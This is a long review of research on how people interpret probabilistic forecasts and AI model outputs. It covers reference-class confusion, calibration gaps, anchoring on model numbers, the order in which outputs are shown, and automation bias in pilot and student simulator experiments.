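The evidence that people round forecasts this way is partly anecdotal. An Italian meteorologist told Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005), in *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, that journalists given a percentage turn it into "it will rain" or "it will not rain". People working with AI seem to take some account of how certain it is. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants rated their confidence in their own decisions on a seven-point scale. Their ratings averaged about 5.9 when the AI's certainty was high and between 5.5 and 5.7 when it was low. If they had taken in only the AI's verdict, they should have been equally confident in both cases, unless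 the low-certainty cases were also harder.

### What the percentage refers to

A probability for a single event does not specify its *reference class*, the group of cases it describes. Gigerenzer and colleagues give the example of a psychiatrist who told patients that Prozac carried a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem. He meant that three to five out of every 10 patients have such problems, but many thought that something would go wrong in 30–50% of their sexual encounters.

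"'A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow': How Does the Public Understand Probabilistic Weather Forecasts?" surveyed 750 people in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin, Milan and New York about what such a forecast means. Meteorologists mean that it rains on three out of 10 days that follow conditions like today's. About two-thirds of respondents in New York chose this meaning, but only a fifth to a third did in the European cities. The most popular answer in Europe was that it will rain for 30% of the time, and others thought it would rain in 30% of the region. Both misreadings imply that it will definitely rain for part of the day or somewhere in the region. A few people thought that three out of 10 meteorologists expected rain.

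People who had lived with rain probabilities for more of their lives were only slightly more likely to choose the right meaning (the correlation was 0.2). Official explanations could add to the confusion. For example, the Dutch weather service's website described a chance of 30–70% as both "possible" and "in some places".

The survey may overstate the misunderstanding, because the correct option, "It will rain on 30% of the days like tomorrow", is oddly worded and could put off people who understood the forecast. The misreadings also had little effect on a simple decision. People who chose the correct meaning said they would take an umbrella at an average rain probability of 56%, compared with 54% for those who chose "time" and 51% for those who chose "region".

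A model's "70% pneumonia" is open to similar misreadings. A patient might take it as a measure of how severe the disease is. A physician might confuse it with the model's overall accuracy, which developers also report as a percentage. A model that is correct for 90% of all patients can be correct for only 60% of those it is unsure of. Writing "Of 100 patients with this output, about 70 have pneumonia" removes the ambiguity by naming the reference class. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) used this format to tell participants in an experiment how many times out of 10 the model was correct on similar individuals.

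### Judging a probability by one outcome

A single outcome can refute a probability only if that probability was 0% or 100%. If a model gives a patient a 70% chance of pneumonia and the patient turns out to be healthy, that does not show the model was wrong, although it is tempting to think so. If a calibrated model gives 70% to 100 patients, about 30 of them should be healthy. If all 100 had pneumonia, the model's figure would have been much too low.

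A streak of surprises is stronger evidence against the model than a single one, but weaker than it seems. If three patients each have a 70% chance of pneumonia, the chance that none has it is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%, assuming the cases are independent. That figure applies to three patients chosen in advance. In a series of 100 such patients, the chance of at least one run of three without pneumonia is about 86%. A physician who uses the model for long enough will almost certainly see such a run, and she will probably remember it better than the unremarkable cases around it.

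The physician can use Bayes' rule to work out how much less to trust the model. Suppose she starts with a 10% chance that the model is overconfident, meaning that only half of the patients it scores at 70% have pneumonia, and a 90% chance that it is calibrated. A healthy patient with that score is 1.7 times as probable if the model is overconfident (50% compared with 30%), so seeing one should raise her 10% to 16%. Three in a row are 4.6 times as probable, which should raise it to 34%. She should then trust the model less but still think it is probably calibrated. A proper check takes many more cases. Even among 100 patients scored at 70%, anything from 61 to 79 cases of pneumonia would be unsurprising if the model were perfectly calibrated.

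*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment by Rechkemmer and Yin in which people's acceptance of a model's answers depended more on its observed accuracy than on its stated confidence. Giving more weight to observed accuracy is a mistake if people have seen only a few outcomes and the stated confidence is well calibrated, but it would be sensible after hundreds of outcomes or if the stated confidence is unreliable. The finding is therefore consistent with people judging forecasts by too few outcomes, but does not establish that they do.

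### Overreacting to weak evidence and underreacting to strong evidence

A reader may know that a flag makes disease more likely and still misjudge by how much. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024) found in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* that people infer too much from weak evidence and too little from strong evidence.

In their first experiment, 500 people were told that a computer had picked either a green or a purple deck, with equal probability. One deck had more spades and the other had more diamonds. Participants knew the exact numbers, saw one card from the chosen deck and estimated the probability that the deck was green or purple, with a chance of a bonus for accuracy. If 60% of the green deck and 40% of the purple deck are spades, a spade means a 60% chance that the deck is green. The researchers used 16 strengths of evidence, with correct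 answers from just over 50% to about 95%. Earlier experiments of this kind had not included correct answers below 60%, which helps explain why researchers saw underreaction as the normal error.

Measuring the strength of evidence as the logarithm of its likelihood ratio, Augenblick and colleagues found that a simple formula fitted the answers well:

perceived strength = 0.88 × (true strength)^0.76

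The formula gives these typical answers. The last column is *b*, the weight on new evidence, which is 1 for a reader who follows Bayes' rule.

| Likelihood ratio | Correct answer | Typical answer | Weight *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.02 | 50.5% | 51.1% | 2.3 |
| 1.2 | 55% | 56.5% | 1.3 |
| 1.8 | 64% | 64% | 1.0 |
| 4 | 80% | 76% | 0.8 |
| 19 | 95% | 88% | 0.7 |

The weakest evidence gets the largest weights, but they change the answer by only about a percentage point. Underreaction to strong evidence can cause a much larger error when a condition is rare. Suppose 5% of patients have a disease and a flag has a likelihood ratio of 19. A flagged patient has a 50% chance of being ill, but a physician who underreacts as the formula predicts will estimate 28%. People make the same error with playing cards, so an experimenter could be wrong to conclude that she distrusts machines.

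Augenblick and colleagues suggest that people can tell which way evidence points but have only a rough idea of its strength. People would therefore shift their estimates of strength toward a middle value, which is too high for weak evidence and too low for strong evidence. In line with this, participants who did worse on a short reasoning test misjudged both kinds of evidence more, and those with more practice at the task misjudged both less. When participants could pay to see up to three cards, they bought too many weak ones and too few strong ones.

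The pattern also appears outside card problems. The researchers asked 500 basketball fans to estimate a team's chance of winning as a hypothetical game progressed. Fans overreacted to baskets in the first quarter, which reveal little about who will win, and underreacted to baskets in the fourth, which reveal much more. Prices in sports betting and stock-option markets showed similar errors, even though traders had money at stake.

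Augenblick and colleagues note exceptions, since people may ignore very weak evidence or not know which way it points. The effect probably matters more for flags, whose strength a physician has to work out, than for calibrated probabilities, which she can often take at face value.

### Mistaking fluent or lengthy answers for accurate ones

Chatbots based on large language models usually answer without giving a probability, so users have to guess from the wording how reliable an answer is. Researchers can get a better estimate from inside the model, which calculates a probability for each word it might write next, including the letter of a multiple-choice answer.

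*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared language models' internal probabilities with people's confidence in the models' answers. In two experiments, 301 people read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or GPT-4o and estimated the probability that each was correct. When people saw a model's ordinary explanations, their estimates matched its accuracy much less closely than its internal probabilities did. The researchers call this difference the *calibration gap*. On multiple-choice questions, people mostly erred by overestimating the models' accuracy.

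People were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. For a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, the models' internal probabilities were higher for the right answer 75–78% of the time. People's estimates were higher for the right answer 59–60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

The choice of questions may have caused some of the overestimation. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so the models answered only 50–63% correctly. Participants who knew roughly how accurate chatbots usually are would have guessed too high. The choice of questions can't explain why participants were so bad at telling right answers from wrong ones, but that may not be a bias either. Most participants lacked expertise in the subjects, and an ordinary explanation may contain few clues that an answer is wrong.

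The second experiment gives clearer evidence of a bias. Participants saw a long explanation, a short one or none, combined with a statement that the model was sure, somewhat sure or not sure. Each question appeared about equally often in every version, so length was unrelated to whether an answer was correct. People still trusted answers with long explanations more than those with short ones, and trusted answers with no explanation least. The extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. They succeeded 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with none, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

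Participants rated the model's answers lower when the wording included "not sure". Steyvers and colleagues then analyzed only the ratings where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, and both gaps narrowed. They did not test a chatbot that hedges correctly without this selection. The matched wording also did not make participants' own multiple-choice answers more accurate, probably because they had little knowledge of their own to use when the model's confidence was low.

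Hedging can help if it appears on the wrong answers. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration*, hedges placed exactly on wrong answers cut acceptance from 59% to 34%, but the model's own hedging worked less well. The paper also describes a study by Kim and colleagues in which hedging made people less confident and less likely to accept answers, but not more accurate.

A user can correctly read the percentage a chatbot gives for its confidence and still be misled, because the figure itself may be unreliable. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models stated an average confidence of 88% but were right 79% of the time, and were more overconfident on harder questions. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models and found that the most accurate was not the best calibrated and newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones.

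### Effects on people's confidence in themselves

Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, found that a model's confidence affects how sure people are of both its answers and the answers they reach alone. The first effect is appropriate, but a model's confidence should not make people surer of answers they reach alone unless it is evidence about their own ability.

The 270 participants used details such as age, education and occupation to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. They made 40 predictions alone, then 40 with an AI, then 40 more alone, and stated their confidence each time. In the AI stage, they made their own prediction before seeing the AI's. The AI was right 80% of the time and its average confidence was 80.4%, so it was close to calibrated. Participants' own predictions were right only 64% of the time, and their accuracy did not improve significantly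 between stages.

Participants' confidence in their own predictions moved closer to the AI's confidence of 80.4% while they worked with it. It remained closer after the AI was removed, though the effect was weaker. Participants who learned after each prediction whether it was correct shifted less, and in the last stage the gap between their confidence and the AI's was no longer significantly different from the initial gap. This is a reason to show people their own results as well as the model's.

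The shift made calibration worse for most participants. During the AI stage, 201 of the 270 were overconfident but less confident than the AI. If someone is right 64% of the time and 72% confident, raising her confidence to 76% makes her more overconfident. Another 25 people were more confident than the AI, so moving toward 80% improved their calibration. Before working with the AI, more accurate participants had been slightly more confident than less accurate ones, but that relationship disappeared in the later stages.

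All the participants saw the AI's confidence, so the experiment can't show how much their own confidence would have changed with practice alone. Practice might have made people more confident, although Li and colleagues point out that some participants who started out more confident than the AI became less confident.

Among people who used the AI as an adviser, those with poorer calibration were less likely to follow its advice, whether right or wrong, and made less accurate final decisions. This is probably because people who are surer of themselves are less willing to change their minds. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that each extra point of confidence people had before seeing the AI's answer lowered their odds of switching to a conflicting recommendation by about 42%. A model that displays high confidence could therefore make some users less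 likely to follow it.

People's confidence differed from the AI's by an average of 8 percentage points for their initial predictions and 3 points for their final decisions. This convergence isn't necessarily a bias, because someone who adopts a calibrated model's answer for lack of better information should adopt its confidence too.

### Whether showing confidence improves decisions

Zhang and colleagues had used the income task to test whether displaying a model's confidence helps. Their 72 participants made a prediction and then chose between it and the model's. Without confidence figures, they switched to the model's prediction about equally often whether its confidence was high or low. With the figures, they switched more often when its confidence was above 80%, which suggests they understood the numbers, but their final decisions were no more accurate than without the figures.

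The reason may have been the task rather than a misreading. Participants were right 65% of the time and the model 75%. Cases that were hard for the model were also hard for people, and the model did better at every level of confidence. A participant who knew this would generally have done best by following the model even when it was unsure, so understanding its confidence perfectly could have done little to improve her decisions.

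A confidence figure can help most when people have information the model lacks. To help, it also has to be higher when the model is right than when it is wrong, a property that *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) calls metacognitive sensitivity. Even then, people may not act on it. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions with AI help, the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether they switched answers.

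How a system displays its uncertainty also affects how people use its answers. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared several displays in a large experiment with a language model. Marking uncertainty on individual words or word fragments made people agree with the AI more often but did not make them better at finding its errors. Giving one rating for the whole answer made people less confident in their own final answers. When the display marked uncertainty in the relationships an answer described, people clicked fewer links, did fewer web searches, and said they relied more on the AI and its uncertainty information.

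## Anchoring on the model's number

*Anchoring* occurs when a person's final estimate stays closer to an earlier number than that number justifies as evidence. If a reader sees a model's probability before making her own estimate, her estimate can end up too close to the model's, even if she fully understands what the probability means.

In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Tversky and Kahneman asked people to estimate percentages, such as the share of African countries in the United Nations. Participants watched a wheel of fortune produce a number between 0 and 100, said whether the true figure was higher or lower, and then gave their own estimate. The median estimate was 25% in the group that started from 10 and 45% in the group that started from 65. The spin carries no information about the United Nations, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the two groups should have given the same answers.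 Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

The anchor can also be a number people work out themselves. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers from 1 to 8. The median estimate was 2,250 among students shown the numbers in descending order and 512 among those shown them in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. The students had apparently multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted the result too little.

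A correct probability can be an anchor too. In another experiment, most people preferred betting on drawing seven red marbles in a row from a bag that was 90% red to betting on drawing one from a bag that was half red. The first bet wins 48% of the time and the second 50%. Tversky and Kahneman attributed this preference to people starting from the 90% and adjusting too little. A physician could make the same mistake with a model that gives each of seven findings a 90% probability. If the model's errors are independent, the chance that all seven findings are correct is only 48%.

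### Why it happens and how reliable it is

Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start at the anchor, adjust, and stop too soon. Suppose a physician would find any risk between 20% and 40% plausible for a patient. She would stop at 40% if she started from 70%, and at 20% if she started from 5%.

Strack and Mussweiler proposed a different mechanism, *selective accessibility*, in *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect*. When the physician asks herself whether the risk is above or below 70%, the question makes her think of reasons it might be that high, and those reasons then come to mind more easily when she makes her own estimate. So the comparison should have no effect if she would have thought of the same reasons anyway. Bahník and Strack (2016) reported experiments with this result in *Overlap of accessible information undermines the anchoring effect*.

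The two accounts suggest different remedies. If people stop adjusting too soon, more time may help. If they recall one-sided evidence, they should deliberately look for evidence on the other side. But there is evidence against both accounts. In *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025) consider the recall account, known as selective accessibility, already refuted by other researchers' experiments. They tested the adjustment account in four preregistered studies with 898 people. In one study, a time limit cut the average response from about 10 seconds to 4, but anchoring was not significantly stronger. Across all four, the correlation between time pressure and anchoring was 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero. Röseler and colleagues still favor some kind of adjustment, perhaps one in which people move their estimates back and forth.

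The anchoring effect is better established than its explanations. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 results, found that high and low anchors moved average estimates about 0.8 standard deviations apart. At that difference, a random person who saw the high anchor would give a higher estimate than a random person who saw the low one about 72% of the time. The effect remained large after a correction for publication bias.

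Anchoring was smaller or absent, however, when the anchor was a random number. In an experiment in which 316 people rolled a ten-sided die to generate a price for a bottle of wine, the researchers found no anchoring. Some of the effect in other experiments may therefore come from people taking the number as a hint, which is often reasonable. The answer format may also matter. In the studies by Röseler and colleagues, anchoring was robust when people typed a number, but not when they used a visual scale or chose between two options. Users of machine-learning models often choose between two options.

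### Giving people more time with a model

If people stay near a model's answer because adjusting takes effort, extra time should help them reject it when it is wrong. Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020) with 47 online workers, who predicted whether students would pass or fail a class. The workers saw ten details about each student, such as absences and past failures, and an AI's prediction. The researchers told the workers the AI was 85% accurate and chose 15 practice cases on which that was true. They then reversed eight correct predictions in the 36 test cases, so the AI was right on only 58% of them.

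Participants had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each test case. On the reversed predictions, they disagreed with the AI 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. On the other cases, they disagreed about 10% of the time, however long they had. Rastogi and colleagues concluded that more time reduces anchoring, though their estimate was imprecise, with each additional second raising disagreement by between 0.1 and 1.8 percentage points.

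A simpler explanation is that people with more time learn more from the student's details. With better evidence of their own, they should overrule a wrong prediction more often, even if the prediction never anchored them. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, also found a stronger pull toward the AI under time pressure, and the same explanation could apply there.

In a second experiment with 479 people, Rastogi and colleagues withheld three of the most informative details from the AI, so participants had information it lacked. The researchers classed a prediction as low-confidence when the AI gave it a probability below 75%, and gave some groups more time for those cases. The AI alone was right about 60% of the time.

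| Group | Seconds for low-confidence cases | Accuracy on all cases | Accuracy when a low-confidence prediction was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 25 | 61.9% | 61.8% |
| AI, equal time for every case | 18 | 61.5% | 36.4% |
| AI, time set at random | 10 or 25 | 61.1% | 36.2% |
| AI, more time when its confidence was low | 25 | 61.0% | 37.5% |
| The same, with a "low" or "high" confidence label | 25 | 61.9% | 43.8% |

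Extra time alone made almost no difference, which fits the null results of Röseler and colleagues better than the first experiment. Accuracy on these cases rose only in the group that also saw the confidence label. Rastogi and colleagues acknowledge that they can't isolate the label's effect, because no group saw labels without the change in timing. The AI was right on 70% of high-confidence cases and about 60% overall, so its low-confidence predictions were right only about half the time. Participants who gave these predictions less weight may simply have been using the label correctly.

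### When following the model is what Bayes' rule requires

People who saw the AI's wrong predictions did much worse on those cases than people working alone, and Rastogi and colleagues treat this as evidence of anchoring bias. Collins (2025) objects in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?* that a model's output is evidence, and using evidence is not a bias even when it leads to a worse decision. To avoid doing worse when the AI was wrong, participants would have had to ignore it completely. They would then have lost its help when it was right, and on those cases the groups with AI clearly outperformed the group without it.

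The information participants had supports Collins, because the researchers told them the AI was 85% accurate and the practice cases confirmed it. Suppose a participant is 70% sure from a student's details that the student will fail, but the AI predicts a pass. If the AI is right 85% of the time for both passing and failing students, its prediction has a likelihood ratio of 5.7. The chance of a pass rises from 30% to 71%, so she should switch. Had she known the AI's true accuracy in the first experiment, which was 58%, the likelihood ratio would have been only 1.4 and the chance of a pass 37%, so she should have kept her answer.

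Rastogi and colleagues define anchoring bias as a weight above 1 on the AI's output (the weight *b* in the formula adapted from Grether), but they measure how often people agree with the AI. Agreement rises with *b*, but it also rises with the accuracy people believe the AI has, and a perfect Bayesian would often agree with it. Without knowing how often, we can't tell whether disagreeing with 48% of the reversed predictions is too little. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) has the same problem, because it measures "anchoring on AI" as the distance between people's final price estimates and the AI's.

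Collins also argues that people usually move too little toward a good model's number. He cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people working with AI usually did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. But Guo and colleagues showed that such losses can also come from following the model on the wrong cases. Collins is right that moving toward evidence is not a bias, but people can move further than the evidence warrants. An experiment can detect this only if it measures how far they should have moved.

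### Altered scores for defendants

If researchers change a model's output at random, any resulting difference in people's estimates must come from the output, but this may not settle whether people anchored on it. Two experiments made such changes with COMPAS, a program that many US state courts use to predict whether a defendant will commit another crime.

In the first experiment, 225 online workers read profiles of 40 real defendants and predicted whether each would reoffend within two years. COMPAS predicted correctly for 65% of these defendants. Workers who saw only the profiles were right 54.2% of the time, and those who also saw the COMPAS scores 51.0%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A written warning about the program's possible racial bias made no significant difference either.

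In the second experiment, one group saw scores three points below the real ones and another saw scores three points above, within the limits of the scale. The workers' own risk ratings averaged 3.88 in the first group and 5.96 in the second, so the scores influenced them. This is consistent with the first experiment, which measured accuracy, because scores can change many predictions without changing accuracy if the improvements and new mistakes cancel out.

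The researchers concluded that the scores acted as anchors and biased people's judgement. But the workers didn't know the scores had been altered. They had good reason to move toward what they believed was the output of a real risk-assessment program, because their own judgement was barely better than chance. Someone can get the temperature wrong without reasoning badly if she reads a thermometer that someone else has secretly set five degrees too high.

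The size of the movement doesn't show a bias either. The two groups saw scores that differed by at most six points, and their ratings differed by about two, so the ratings moved at least a third as far as the scores. If a worker thought the score was about as accurate as her own rating, and the two had independent errors, her best estimate would be their average, which moves half as far as the score. A movement of a third might be too much, too little or about right, depending on what the workers believed about COMPAS.

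### What would isolate anchoring

An experimenter can remove this ambiguity by telling participants truthfully that a number is worthless, so that a Bayesian would not adjust their estimate at all. In four experiments, people still adjusted their estimates toward advice the researchers had described as useless. The effect remained after the researchers accounted for how much participants had meant to use the advice. This is good evidence that a number can shift people's estimates without their intending it. It doesn't show how much anchoring adds when the number comes from a useful model, because the effect might be smaller when people already have a good reason to adjust.

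For a useful model, the experimenter has to calculate the benchmark from each participant's first estimate and the model's true accuracy. A final answer above that benchmark doesn't prove that a physician anchored on the model's number, because she may instead have overestimated how strong the output was as evidence.

To separate those errors, the experimenter can use a case where the model's number is higher than the physician's estimate but is evidence against disease. Suppose a model is calibrated in a clinic where half the patients are ill, and it gives one patient a 40% probability. Because 40% is below that clinic's base rate of 50%, it is evidence against disease, with a likelihood ratio of two-thirds. A physician in another clinic whose own estimate is 10% should lower it to about 7%, assuming that the clinics differ only in how common the disease is and that her information doesn't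 overlap with the model's. If she gives the output too much weight as evidence, she will go below 7%. If the 40% anchors her, she will stay above 7% and might even rise above 10%. The experimenter would first have to check that she understands why 40% is a low output, since misunderstanding it would also push her answer up.

### Seeing the output first or last

Another test, which needs no benchmark, varies the order in which people see the evidence. Under Bayes' rule, order makes no difference, so radiologists who examine an X-ray and then see the model's output should reach the same conclusion as those who see both together. If order changes the answers, at least one group is departing from Bayes' rule.

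In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) compared two ways of showing a model's output to 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. The model gave a confidence figure for every finding and flagged those at 60% or above. Eleven radiologists saw this output from the start. The other eight recorded a provisional diagnosis, then saw the output and could revise their diagnosis.

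Radiologists' final diagnoses matched the model's output on 91% of findings when they saw the output from the start and 89% when they saw it afterwards. The difference looks small because most findings were absent, and both the radiologists and the model usually marked them absent. When the model flagged a finding, radiologists reported it 71% of the time if they saw the output from the start and 65% if they saw it afterwards. The gap came from findings that were not critical to the animal's health. For critical findings that the model flagged, the rates were 67% and 65%.

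Fogliato and colleagues also examined how radiologists responded around the 60% threshold for flagging a finding. A finding at 61% is hardly more likely to be present than one at 59%, and the radiologists could see the confidence figures, so the flag gave them almost no extra evidence. Yet among those who saw the output from the start, the estimated chance of reporting a finding jumped by 24 percentage points at the threshold. Collins's objection doesn't explain this jump, because radiologists following the evidence would respond to the confidence figure, which barely changes there.

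But the flag probably did not cause all 24 points. Radiologists who saw the output later also showed an 11-point jump, even though they had made nearly all their diagnoses before any flag appeared. Findings just above the threshold may have been easier to see on these X-rays than those just below it. The difference between the groups, about 13 points, is a better estimate of the effect of seeing the flag early. This effect resembles rounding a probability to yes or no, so it may not be anchoring on a number in Tversky and Kahneman's sense.

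Seeing the model's output early did not clearly make the radiologists more or less accurate. On findings where experts rarely disagree, when the model was right, radiologists who saw its output early were right 96% of the time, compared with 94% for those who saw it later. When the model was wrong, the figures were 62% and 66%. Overall accuracy was 91% and 90%, and the study was too small to detect such a difference reliably.

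### What committing to an answer first achieves and costs

Giving a provisional answer before seeing the model's output protects the user's own reading of the case from the model's influence. Fogliato and colleagues expected this step to slow radiologists down, but the two groups took about equally long, averaging 189 and 191 seconds per X-ray. The times varied so much between radiologists that a real difference could have gone unnoticed.

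The larger problem was that radiologists who had committed to an answer hardly used the model. They changed only 70 of 10,560 provisional diagnoses, and when their first answer differed from the model's, they switched about 5% of the time. The model was 94% accurate, while their final answers were 90% accurate and differed from the model's on about 11% of findings. Each finding is either present or absent, so exactly one side was right in every disagreement, and the model's four-point lead means it was right in roughly two-thirds of them. If the expert majority vote used as the correct answer was reliable, switching every time would have corrected about twice as many diagnoses as it spoiled.

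This suggests that the first judgement had itself become an anchor, as the students' partial multiplications did. But the radiologists may have been reluctant for other reasons. Reopening a finished diagnosis takes effort, people dislike reversing themselves, and the radiologists knew that no animal's treatment depended on their answers. Those who saw the output late found it useful for 17% of images, compared with 36% among those who saw it from the start. They were also less likely to want a second opinion when they reported something the model hadn't flagged (6% compared with 11%).

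In other experiments, people were more willing to revise their first answers. In *(De)Noise* (2024), people who reviewed their own numerical estimates alongside an algorithm's moved most of them toward the algorithm's, but left a fair number unchanged. People may find it easier to adjust a number slightly than to change a "no" to a "yes". Fogliato and colleagues also describe three earlier studies with laypeople. Asking for a first answer slightly improved predictions in one, reduced reliance on wrong advice in another, and made no detectable difference in the third.

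People may also dismiss advice because they get it on every case. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) found that participants responded much more strongly to an algorithm's advice when they received it for only some of their predictions. In a group that received advice at random, those who got less of it tended to respond to it more. Showing a model's output less often could make people take it more seriously, but they would lose its help on the other cases.

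## Automation bias and the cockpit experiments that defined it

Automation bias, in its original sense, means letting an automated output replace checks that a person could have made. A reader who anchors on a model's number, by contrast, may still have studied everything else on her screen. In *Automation Bias*, a study of professional pilots, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues trace the errors to "the use of automated cues as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking". This definition concerns how people reach a decision, whereas the economists' definition by weights concerns only the decision itself.

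*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, defines two kinds of error that the bias produces. People make an *omission error* when they fail to notice a problem because the automated aid did not detect it. They make a *commission error* when they follow an automated directive without verifying it or despite contradictory information. A radiologist makes an omission error if she overlooks a visible tumor because the model did not flag the image, and a commission error if she reports a tumor because the model flagged a spot that is plainly a scratch on the film.

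Both definitions require that other information could have revealed the mistake. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) treats this requirement as part of the concept. A pilot who follows a wrong navigation instruction may be biased if her instruments visibly disagree with it, but not if she has nothing to compare it with.

*Complacency*, a closely related term, means monitoring an automated process too little to catch its failures. Researchers have mostly observed it in people with other tasks competing for their attention, such as a pilot who stops watching the autopilot while she deals with the radio. Automation bias concerns decisions made with an aid's advice and doesn't require a competing task. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera that found automation bias in people whose only task was to interpret heart traces or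 look for cancer in scans.

### Eighty students and a fallible aid

Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick gave 80 students the same simulated flying task, half with an automated aid and half without. The comparison was necessary because people miss gauge readings even without an aid, so counting only the aided students' misses couldn't show that the aid caused them.

Each student used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a marker on a map, and watched a set of gauges for readings in the red. A gauge went back to normal after ten seconds if the student did nothing. Over eight trials of about eight minutes each, 100 events required a response. One group had an aid that announced events and told students how to respond. The researchers warned this group that the aid could miss events or give faulty advice, but said that the gauges and the map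 were always right. The aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong directive at six others.

| Events | Number | Students with the aid | Students without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid silent | 6 | 2.44 missed | 0.18 missed |
| Aid's directive wrong | 6 | 3.92 directives followed | No directive to follow |
| Aid correct | 88 | 83.03 correct responses | 71.85 correct responses |
| All events | 100 | 88.67 correct responses | 83.68 correct responses |

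Aided students missed 41% of the events the aid failed to announce, compared with 3% for unaided students. Even a wrong button press counted as noticing an event, which may be why unaided students did better on these six events than on the 88 others. All but one of the aided students followed at least one wrong directive, and 23% followed all six.

The discussion in Skitka's report gives the aided group's accuracy on the six unannounced events as 65%, but 2.44 misses out of six is an accuracy of 59%. The 65% is probably the commission error rate, reported there by mistake, since 3.92 errors out of six is 65%. Aviation Today's article on the journal version, *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), gives error rates of 65% for false prompts and 41% for missed events.

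The aid was still worth having. Compared with unaided students, aided students got about 11 more correct responses on the 88 ordinary events. They got about two fewer on the silent events and four fewer on the wrong directives, for a net gain of about five. Someone who looked only at the 12 events where the aid failed would have concluded that students should switch it off. If the aid had failed on about 20% of events instead of 12%, and students had relied on it just as much, it would have stopped helping.

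By the Bayesian benchmark, a student who has seen the gauges clearly makes an error by following a wrong directive, because the gauges are always right and the aid's message adds no information. Omission errors are harder to judge because the aid's silence is also evidence. The aid announced 94% of events, so its silence cut the odds of an event to about a seventeenth, and a student who was also tracking a target with a joystick had some reason to check the gauges less often. But aided students did not track the target significantly better than unaided ones, and they found the task equally difficult. If they saved attention by not checking, the researchers' measures did not show a benefit from it.

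A second experiment, which also compared kinds of training, found no significant difference in errors between students working alone and those working in pairs. The 144 students used the same sort of aid and, on average, missed 1.85 of six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of six wrong directives. If each member of a pair had independently missed 31% of the unannounced events, both would have missed the same one only about 10% of the time, so partners evidently did not act as independent checks. Both could see the aid's messages, and the co-pilots also had multiplication problems to solve. People may also make less effort when they share a task, which psychologists call social loafing.

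### Pilots and a false fire warning

Mosier and colleagues tested pilots of "glass-cockpit" aircraft, which present flight information on computer displays. Professionals might rely on an aid less than students new to a simulator would. According to Aviation Today, the pilots flew simulated trips from Los Angeles to San Francisco during which the alert system falsely reported an engine fire. The researchers had reminded them that five other indicators could confirm a fire. Virtually all the pilots shut down the engine anyway. On a questionnaire afterwards, they said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

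On the questionnaire, the pilots judged that the risks favored leaving the engine running. Their answers rule out defending the shutdown on the grounds that ignoring a real fire would be far worse than losing an engine for no reason. But the pilots answered at a desk, without an alarm in front of them, so their answers may describe how they thought a pilot should act better than how they weighed the risks in flight.

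Mosier and colleagues report that when the pilots explained their decisions, they also tended to "remember" absent cues that they would have expected to see. A pilot who believes she saw confirming evidence has no reason to think she skipped a check, so she is unlikely to learn from the mistake. These false memories also make interviews a poor way to find out what people looked at.

Mosier and colleagues tried to make some pilots feel more accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable, regardless of this attempt, were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. Conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check carefully, so this does not show that making other pilots feel accountable would improve their performance. Jovchevski and colleagues note that experienced pilots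 in this study were more prone to omission errors than inexperienced ones.

Every pilot who faced the false fire had the alert system, so we can't tell how many would have shut down the engine without it. An earlier simulator study by Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992) had a comparison group. An electronic checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire, and 75% did. Among pilots with a traditional paper checklist, 25% made the same mistake.

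### Whether people trusted the aid too much

The students in the first experiment underestimated how reliable the aid was. It announced 94% of events, but on average they estimated 81%. It also gave the right directive 94% of the time, and they estimated 82%. A student who expects nearly one directive in five to be wrong has more reason to check the gauges than one who knows the true figure, so a simple overestimate of reliability can't explain the errors.

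Trust may still explain why some students made more errors than others. The questionnaire asked how often the aid had failed to announce an event and how often it had given a wrong directive. Students who gave higher estimates of wrong directives made fewer errors, with correlations of −0.35 for omission errors and −0.44 for commission errors. Skitka's report states the opposite, that students who felt the aid was most reliable were the least likely to err. It seems to treat the students' estimates of how often the aid failed as estimates of its reliability.

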